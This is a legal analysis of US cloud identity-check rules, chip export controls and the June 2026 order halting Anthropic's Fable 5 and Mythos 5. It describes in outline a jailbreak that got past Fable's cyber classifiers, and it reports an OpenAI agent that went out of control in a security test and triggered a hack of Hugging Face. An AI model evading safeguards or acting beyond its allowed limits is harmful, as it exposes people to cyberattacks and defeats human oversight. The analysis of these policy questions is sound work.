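The provider would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of a corporate customer or has substantial control over it. It could check identities with documents or by other methods, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. It would have to keep the records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify its programme to Commerce every year.

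Foreign resellers would need similar programmes. If a reseller had no working programme, or made no good-faith effort to stop malicious use, the American provider would have to act against it. The provider would have 30 days to end the relationship if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem.

Commerce would publish the technical conditions that made a model's training run reportable, such as the amount of computing used, and update them as the technology changed. Until then, Biden's order set a general threshold of 10^26 computing operations, along with a minimum size for the computing cluster. A provider would have to report any run it knew about, and "knowledge" would include awareness that a run was highly probable. The report would identify the customer and disclose that the run existed.

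Finally, Commerce could forbid accounts or attach conditions to them by imposing one of two "special measures". One would apply to customers from a particular country, if a significant number of people there used American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or resold them to others who did. The other would apply to a particular foreign person with a pattern of such conduct. Commerce would first have to consult other departments and consider the harm to legitimate business. The measure would take effect 30 days after Commerce published its reasons.

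A provider with a good enough programme for detecting abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but it would still have to report training runs. Violations could bring civil and criminal penalties under IEEPA.

### A foreign company rents chips

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a company in Shenzhen wants to rent 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Virginia for 90 days. Under the 2024 proposal, with the temporary threshold still in place, the process would go roughly as follows:

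1. The subsidiary applies for an account and gives its details. Because the rule asks for the individuals behind a company, the provider has to look past the Shenzhen parent to the people who own or control it.
2. The provider checks their identities. If it can't form a reasonable belief about who they are, it follows its own written procedure, which might mean refusing the account.
3. The provider considers whether the customer is training a reportable model. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 40,000 of them perform about 1.2 × 10^26 in 90 days, which is just over the threshold.
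4. The provider reports the customer and the training run to Commerce.

The report would not stop the run. Commerce would need evidence of malicious cyber activity by the company, or by a significant number of people in its country, to close the account with a special measure, and training a model that might later help hackers is not such activity. Commerce could also review the deal under its separate rules on technology from foreign adversaries, but that would take time, and the customer needs the chips for only three months. The proposal would be much better at tracking such purchases than at preventing them, though LawAI describes it as a way to do both.

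The customer could also try to hide by splitting the work among several accounts or using a front company with an American owner. Some commenters in 2021 warned that skilled hackers would get around identity checks. A large training run is harder to hide than a rented server, because few customers need tens of thousands of chips working together.

### What survived the 2025 revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. This removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the resellers' identity checks. Executive Order 13984, which Trump had signed, and the 2015 emergency remained in force, so Commerce still has authority to require identity checks and use special measures.

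The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule. FR Tracker's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), an entry in a database of federal regulations, lists none for the proposal, although the entry is incomplete. A proposed rule is not binding, so American cloud companies have no duty under it to verify foreign customers' identities or report those customers' training runs.

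Executive Order 13984, issued in 2021, would be a weak basis for the training reports, because it deals with identity checks, records and malicious accounts, and a department can use only the IEEPA powers that the president has given it. Commerce might still argue that it could finish the whole rule, because the proposal cites that order, and not Executive Order 14110, as a source of authority. The president could easily restore authority for the reports by signing a new order under the 2015 emergency.

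### Controlling the chips instead

In November 2026 Commerce took up foreign use of rented chips again, this time under the Export Control Reform Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the exporter knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

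The rule applies to the chips because Commerce had long treated cloud computing as outside its export regulations. It took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. So a Chinese company that couldn't buy a restricted chip could rent time on one in another country. Commerce has now made the export of the chip depend on who will use it remotely, without fully abandoning its old position.

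The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the limit. The 40,000 chips in the Singapore example total more than fifty times the limit. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the limit also applies to the combined power of data centres that work as a unit, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading a customer's work across linked sites.

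The rule also applies to later changes of use. If a data centre in Japan imports chips for local customers and later wants to rent a large number to a Chinese company, it needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of Commerce's statements about the legality of these earlier arrangements "contestable".

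The new rule and the 2024 proposal overlap only partly:

| | 2024 proposal | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Law | IEEPA | Export Control Reform Act |
| Main duty | Verify foreign customers and report large training runs | Get a licence before supplying or using the chips for certain customers |
| Foreign customers | From any country | From China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |
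| Chips in Virginia | Yes | No, because nobody exports them |
| Chips in Japan | Yes, unless a foreign company or subsidiary provides the service | Yes |
| Status | Apparently never final | In force since 19 November 2026 |

The most important gap in the new rule is that it does not cover renting chips located in the United States. The Singapore subsidiary could still rent its 40,000 chips in Virginia without triggering the new licence requirement, although other export rules would apply if, for example, the provider knew the work supported a foreign weapons programme.

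Export licences can also include identity checks. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires some applicants to show that the company receiving the chips will screen remote users, and to list remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Commerce has thus used export law to get some of the information it wanted from the 2024 proposal, but only about chips that need such a licence.

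### Investment in Chinese AI companies

IEEPA was also the legal basis for limits on American investment in Chinese AI. Biden declared an emergency over the issue in August 2023, and the Treasury's rules took effect in January 2025. They bar Americans from certain investments in companies from China, Hong Kong or Macau that develop AI systems for military use or train models with more than 10^25 operations. Investors must notify the Treasury of some deals involving smaller models. Congress gave the programme its own statutory basis in December 2025.

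A Chinese company is a party to these deals, so they clearly involve a foreign interest. The rules also restrict money and the management help that often comes with it, neither of which is an import or export of information. They can slow a Chinese developer by making fundraising harder, but they don't apply to its models or to an American developer that takes no part in such a deal.

### Why the cloud rules met less resistance

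Biden's 2023 order also used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most capable models report on their training, security and safety test results. Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry groups questioned whether this was legal. According to LawAI, they argued publicly that the act is about producing things, not restricting them, and that AI is not a national emergency.

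LawAI finds those arguments weak but acknowledges that the reporting duties were unusual. The government had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of defence industries, but these duties had no end date. In 1992 George H. W. Bush said that using the power in peacetime to collect data from American companies would "intrude inappropriately" into their owners' lives. LawAI calls the use of IEEPA for the cloud rules "considerably less controversial".

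The law helps explain the difference. The Defense Production Act duties applied to American companies' own work, whether or not a foreigner was involved. The cloud rules cover contracts with foreign customers, which supply the foreign interest IEEPA requires. IEEPA also expressly lets the president demand records about such dealings. Renting out chips also looks more like leasing machinery than exporting information.

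But this is partly because the cloud rules never took effect, so nobody had to comply with them or had much reason to sue. The objections Commerce reported from 2021 were mainly practical, such as the cost and the risk that foreign customers would move to other countries' providers. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal but calls the proposed measures ineffective. Commenters did raise one objection about legal authority, arguing that the 2021 order did not cover cloud companies' foreign subsidiaries, and Commerce agreed to leave them out.

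A provider that did sue could point out that the checks also affect Americans. To find its foreign customers, it has to ask all its customers who they are, including a bakery in Ohio with no foreign involvement in its account. The proposal limits this problem by exempting accounts from the rest of the rule once the provider has established that they belong to Americans. A court would probably accept a few questions as a necessary part of regulating foreign accounts, but that argument would weaken as the government collected more data about Americans.

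### Is renting a computer like hosting TikTok?

Calling a transaction a service is not enough to take it outside the informational-materials exception. In the 2020 TikTok rulings, two judges blocked the Commerce Department's ban on hosting the app, even though hosting is a service.

A training run is different because it doesn't carry messages between people. The customer uploads data, the chips do calculations, and the customer takes away a new set of weights. If weights count as information, a ban on the rental would prevent their export. The government could answer that the weights don't exist when the customer rents the chips, so OFAC's "fully created" rule keeps them outside the exception. Even without that rule, a ban would probably survive Judge Beetlestone's test, which looks at a measure's effects, because stopping one foreign company's training run would restrict the general exchange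 of ideas far less than closing TikTok would have.

It should also survive Judge Nichols's test if officials want to keep hackers from building better tools. But Commerce's 2024 definition of a dangerous model includes generating or spreading "disinformation or misinformation" in its list of worrying capabilities. A customer could cite this as evidence that the government wants to control the content the model produces, and a similar concern about propaganda helped defeat the TikTok bans. Commerce could avoid the problem by deleting those words.

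A special measure against a whole country would be much riskier. Cloud companies also host newspapers, video sites and discussion forums. Commerce's definition expressly includes content delivery networks, which the TikTok bans also covered. Closing every account from one country would cut Americans off from much published material. It would probably fail Beetlestone's test, and Nichols's too if officials mentioned propaganda. Commerce could reduce the risk by forbidding only large rentals of AI chips and leaving ordinary web hosting alone.

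Identity checks are easier to defend, but the informational-materials exception rules out regulation as well as bans. An Iranian exile in Turkey who runs a news site on an American server would have to identify himself to the provider and might stop publishing out of fear. The government would argue that the checks apply to every foreign customer regardless of what they publish, and that the burden on publishing is as "tangential" as the travel restriction in *Walsh*. The government would probably win a challenge to the rule as a whole, though a court might protect a publisher who could show a serious danger from being identified.

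### What these rules can and cannot stop

The government can use a narrow special measure or an export licence to keep some foreign developers off American chips. Identity checks can also help after a model's release. If a foreign hacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on rented American servers, Commerce could use a special measure to close the account. Commerce could not stop the hacker from running the model on his own computer or on a Chinese company's servers.

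American rules are much less effective if foreign developers can rent computing power elsewhere. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, support the identity checks but want Commerce to delay the AI monitoring until it has persuaded allies to adopt matching rules. The 2026 rule reduces this problem because it covers American chips in foreign data centres, but its effect still depends on foreign developers needing those chips.

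None of these rules can stop an American developer's release. An American company that trains a model on its own chips, or on chips rented from another American company, is not a foreign customer. Neither publishing the weights nor selling answers from the finished model involves opening a cloud account. Even if Commerce had finalized the 2024 rule as proposed, the developer could have released its model without telling the department.

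The identity checks could still serve as a template for the foreign-access ban, since a developer can't refuse foreign customers without knowing who they are. The president would need a new order to apply such checks to AI services, because Executive Order 13984 covers only infrastructure. He would also have to decide whom to treat as foreign. The 2024 proposal counts anyone located in the United States as a "U.S. person", so a developer could keep serving a French student in Boston but would have to cut her off if she went home to Paris for the summer.

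## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest models. The company couldn't reliably tell which customers were foreign, so it turned the models off for everybody. This is the only time Washington has halted an AI model after its release. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, not IEEPA.

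### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it.

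At 5:21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's staff, unless they were lawful permanent residents. Commerce gave the company about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an article by Spencer Fane, the law firm that later represented a customer against the government.

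The order barred only foreigners from using the models and allowed for a licence, but it led to a total halt because Anthropic did not check its customers' nationality. A total halt is much harder to justify under IEEPA, since it covers sales between Americans, but Commerce never had to justify one because it had restricted only foreigners. A developer that verified nationality at sign-up could have kept serving Americans. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the shutdown also cut off the UK's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models.

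Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply it to organisations listed in an annex. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he had considered the risk of diversion and found the safeguards appropriate. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Fortune (2026) noted that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Officials could vet a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public.

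On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, in a letter that Cybersecurity News (2026) quotes. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides trace the order to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards, but they disagree about how dangerous it was.

Rozenshtein summarises a detailed version of the government's account given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. Sacks said that a company both Anthropic and the government trusted, reportedly Amazon, had shown officials how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that the method made a "cyber weapon" operable. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. Lutnick's letter warned of an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence users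 in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. A member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had warned the White House. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler replied that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of Commerce, does such evaluations.

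Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and which had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It also said it had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the American and British governments and others, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

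The company gave more detail at the end of June, after reviewing a report by Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests.

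Anthropic's comparison with other models is strong evidence that this particular jailbreak gave attackers little they didn't already have, but it doesn't fully answer the government's concern. Fable's safeguards were the only barrier between the public and a model that Anthropic said was better than nearly all human experts at exploiting software flaws, so even a minor bypass could reasonably make officials worry about a worse one. The government has not published its own assessment, so outsiders can't tell whether it had evidence of anything more serious.

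According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official also told reporters that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That reason would have applied no matter how well Anthropic fixed the jailbreak.

Some observers suspected a different motive. Earlier in the year Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. After the June order the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the decision to exclude Anthropic. More than 80 security executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. However, some evidence suggests that this was not a purely personal campaign. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a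 small group of partners at the government's request.

### The "is informed" letter

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, by which Commerce tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Section 4813(a)(15) of the Export Control Reform Act allows these letters. Commerce has regularly used them, often before issuing a public rule, to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it barred every foreigner from models that had not been under any export control.

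Commerce can issue these letters quickly and privately. It doesn't have to ask for public comments, and Kessler told Congress that the letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications get. Using IEEPA would have required a declared emergency, a presidential order and a report to Congress. The government hasn't explained why it chose export law, but speed is a likely reason.

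Lutnick cited two legal authorities. The first was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which requires Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, such as informing a person that an export needs a licence. But these controls apply to technology the government has already identified through a separate interagency process that must include public notice and comment. Officials must also consider how controls would affect the technology's development in the United States and whether they would keep it from spreading abroad.

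Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter of 18 June whether Commerce had followed the process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”*, 2026). Kessler's later testimony that the order had no interagency review makes this authority look weak. Commerce could answer that interim controls exist for dangers that can't wait. But the text lets it skip a full rulemaking on the controls and doesn't obviously let it skip identifying the technology first.

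The second authority was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), a regulation about foreign military intelligence. The text published by BIS lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk of "use in, or diversion to" military-intelligence work in listed countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. It covers any item subject to the export regulations, even one not on Commerce's control list.

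This is a better basis for an urgent order, because the danger of a hacking model in the hands of Chinese intelligence is easy to understand. Mayer Brown accepts that the finding has a factual basis in the public record. Lutnick also restricted access for Germans and Canadians, which is harder to justify. He could argue that this prevents "diversion", since a Chinese officer can easily open an account through Germany. But a ban on every export to every foreigner does not fit the term "specific exports" well, and Harvard Law Review points out that he did not say which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

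### Is using a model an export?

Both authorities require an export, but a customer who sends a question to Fable never receives a copy of the model. Whether such access counts as an export was the most disputed part of the order. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Lutnick treated access as an export when the model was sent out of the United States or released to a foreign person inside the country.

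To treat a Berlin customer's use of the model as an export, Commerce would have to argue that the model leaves the country when its answers do. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" out of the United States, and Anthropic's weights stayed on its servers. Treating remote use as an export also broke with Commerce's long-standing position, and the advisory opinions that set it out were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick signed the letter. An agency can change its interpretation, but it would have to explain why it was abandoning one it had held for fifteen years.

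For a French student in Boston, Commerce would rely on the deemed-export rule, which treats showing controlled technology to her as an export to France. According to the Harvard Law Review, Congress appears to have accepted the rule by leaving it unchanged. The statute supports the rule more firmly, because § 4813(a)(3) expressly covers exports "to foreign persons in the United States".

But the rule applies only to a "release". BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines this as a foreigner's inspection of an item that reveals technology or source code, or an exchange of either in speech or writing. Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough. A Fable customer sees the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. The rule is a much better fit for a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, but a ban on her access would not affect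 ordinary customers.

Commerce could reply that customers can learn a model's abilities by using it. In "distillation", a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own system on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a conversation with a model a release of the model.

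Commerce could avoid the problem by using Rozenshtein's narrower theory that some answers are themselves controlled technology, since an answer plainly reaches the user. But in his letter Lutnick named the models and didn't mention particular answers. The statute defines technology by whether it is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick didn't identify a controlled item for which the models were necessary. Mayer Brown notes in passing that the regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996, when it can't have meant systems like Fable.

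The Harvard Law Review suggests that Anthropic could also have used the exclusion for published software in § 734.7. This seems less promising because Anthropic had let the public use Fable but kept its weights secret. The exclusion would be a more serious obstacle if Commerce sent the same kind of letter about an open-weight model.

### IEEPA's exception inside export law

Harvard Law Review also concludes that using IEEPA would have been "even shakier". Its first reason is that the export regulations have no equivalent to IEEPA's exception for informational materials. This overlooks § 4813(b) of the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the regulations, which bars Commerce from using the Act to restrict the export of "any item that may not be regulated or prohibited" under § 1702(b) of IEEPA, where the exception appears.

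The section makes one allowance, for cases in which the president has made certain findings, but those findings concern donations such as food and medicine. Section 4817, the first authority Lutnick cited, repeats the limit. Its paragraph (b)(4) forbids Commerce to control "any technology" described in § 1702(b). So Anthropic could have argued as follows:

1. IEEPA's exception protects the models, or at least their answers, as information.
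2. Commerce may not use the Export Control Reform Act to restrict the export of anything that exception protects.
3. The June letter restricted exactly that.
4. The letter was therefore unlawful even if remote access is an export.

The second premise is almost a quotation from the statute, so the argument depends on the first. The government used export law instead of IEEPA, but it would still face the same disputes over weights, answers and the Treasury's "fully created" rule.

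The government has one argument that it would lack under IEEPA. IEEPA forbids regulating information "directly or indirectly", but § 4813(b) doesn't repeat those words. Commerce could say that the item it controlled was the model, which is not information, and that the loss of the model's answers was only an indirect result. Anthropic could reply that § 4813(b) refers to whatever may not be regulated under IEEPA's exceptions, including anything protected from indirect regulation. That reply is reasonable, but the text doesn't settle the point.

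In another respect, the exception may protect more people under export law than under IEEPA. It may not help the French student in Boston under IEEPA, because nothing she receives crosses a border. But Commerce can restrict her access under the deemed-export rule only by calling it an export, and officials would then find it awkward to deny that an exception for exports applies.

### A circular exception

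The analysis is harder because IEEPA's informational-materials exception excludes export-controlled items by citing the export act of 1979, which has been largely repealed. If a court treats the 2018 act as the replacement, the rules become circular. Section 4813(b) of the 2018 act bars Commerce from controlling information that IEEPA protects, but IEEPA stops protecting information once Commerce controls it. Commerce could then remove the protection by imposing a control, and § 4813(b) would protect almost no information.

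The opposite reading, that the carve-back covers only technology the government already controlled before the repeal, or nothing at all, causes just as much trouble. Under that reading, Commerce could never restrict new technology that counts as information. Yet Congress wrote § 4817 so that Commerce could control new technology, and the 2018 act defines technology as a kind of information. Congress is unlikely to have granted that power and taken most of it back a few lines later.

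A court could avoid both results by considering a control's purpose. A new control that served the same security purposes as the old ones could fall within the carve-back if it covered only information that raises the danger. Commerce could then still control working code for breaking into a power grid, but not a translated novel. The June order would probably fail this test in part, because it cut foreigners off from both.

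The carve-back's wording also gives developers some support. It applies to exports that are "otherwise controlled", and "otherwise" suggests a control separate from the order under challenge. Lutnick's letter could hardly be both the challenged order and the separate control.

### Would IEEPA have worked better?

With the exception in both statutes, IEEPA looks less inferior than Harvard Law Review suggests.

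| | Export Control Reform Act | IEEPA |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency declaration | Not needed | Needed, though the 2015 cyber emergency might do |
| Foreign connection | An export, or a release to a foreigner | Property in which a foreigner has an interest, such as a customer's contract |
| Remote access | Doubtful | Easier to cover, because the Act extends to dealings in a foreigner's contract |
| Foreign staff who handle weights | Fairly clear | Doubtful |
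| Protection for information | § 4813(b) | § 1702(b)(3) |
| Immediate letter to one company | Yes | No direct equivalent |

The essay's second reason is that the 2019 emergency over foreign communications technology was meant for imports, while Fable was an American export. That is right, but the 2015 emergency over malicious cyber activity would have fit much better. Under it, the president could have forbidden Anthropic to provide the models to foreign customers without anyone having to decide whether a chatbot's reply "releases" a model.

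The third reason is that the Treasury has no equivalent of the "is informed" letter. This is a disadvantage for officials in a hurry, though a president can sign an order quickly. Such an order would also have been public, and the required report to Congress would have given members of both parties the kind of explanation they were asking for a week after the shutdown.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

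Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers went to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Fable 5. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, saying the shutdown threatened its existence.

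Legion asked the court to set aside the order and issue a preliminary injunction. It claimed that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, IEEPA and the Administrative Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Section 4813(b) makes Legion's informational-materials argument relevant even though the case concerns an export-control letter.

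TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion also said no export classification covers AI models hosted in the cloud. That is a good objection to a claim that the models were on Commerce's control list, but § 744.22(b) doesn't require an item to be on the list. Legion's claim under the Administrative Procedure Act had a bigger problem, because section 4821 of the export statute exempts Commerce's work under that statute from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. Legion would probably have had to show that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution, not just that his decision was poorly reasoned.

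The government had not responded by the day after the filing, and a week later it lifted the order. Legion then dropped its suit, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the informational-materials claim. A future order could follow the same course, because a developer losing money every day has good reason to negotiate, and the government can make a lawsuit irrelevant in practice by withdrawing the order before a judge rules.

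### Voluntary reviews and proposed laws

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on AI innovation and security, directing agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to advanced models up to 30 days before release. Developers and the government would also choose "trusted partners" together to use a model early. The partial return of Mythos 5 to selected organisations already closely resembled this arrangement.

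To avoid another shutdown, Anthropic promised to give officials early access, let them test its models and safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, assign staff to the tests and supply computing power for government research. The government thus obtained much of what the testing condition would require without issuing a licence rule that anybody could challenge.

Submitting models for testing is not entirely voluntary. At the July hearing Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". If a developer challenged the use of those tools, Commerce would have to defend the same doubtful reading of "export" in court. Most developers may prefer a month of testing to a lawsuit with an uncertain outcome.

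Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could give future orders a firmer legal basis by publishing technical thresholds and placing the models that meet them in a temporary category on its control list. Other developers would then know in advance what concerned officials. The rule would still have to overcome the objections about remote access and information.

Congress could remove the first objection by passing the Remote Access Security Act, the House's January bill on foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending at the end of June. But unless Congress also changed § 4813(b), a developer could still argue that a model's answers are protected information. A power over foreigners' access also would not let Commerce stop service to Americans.

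Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the June letter to Lutnick, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down those systems. If a system could cause catastrophic harm, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order its developer to do so after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026).

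The bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent went out of control during a security test and triggered a hack of another AI company, Hugging Face. It would let officials intervene in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). It is unclear whether this would cover a case like Fable's, because a jailbroken model does something its developer didn't intend, but at a user's request.

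Anthropic itself wants the government to have a power of this kind. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that officials should be able to block a model if outside assessment finds its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a broader law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. The power to block training would have to come from a new statute, because an American company training a model at home may have no foreign customer for it yet and nothing to export.
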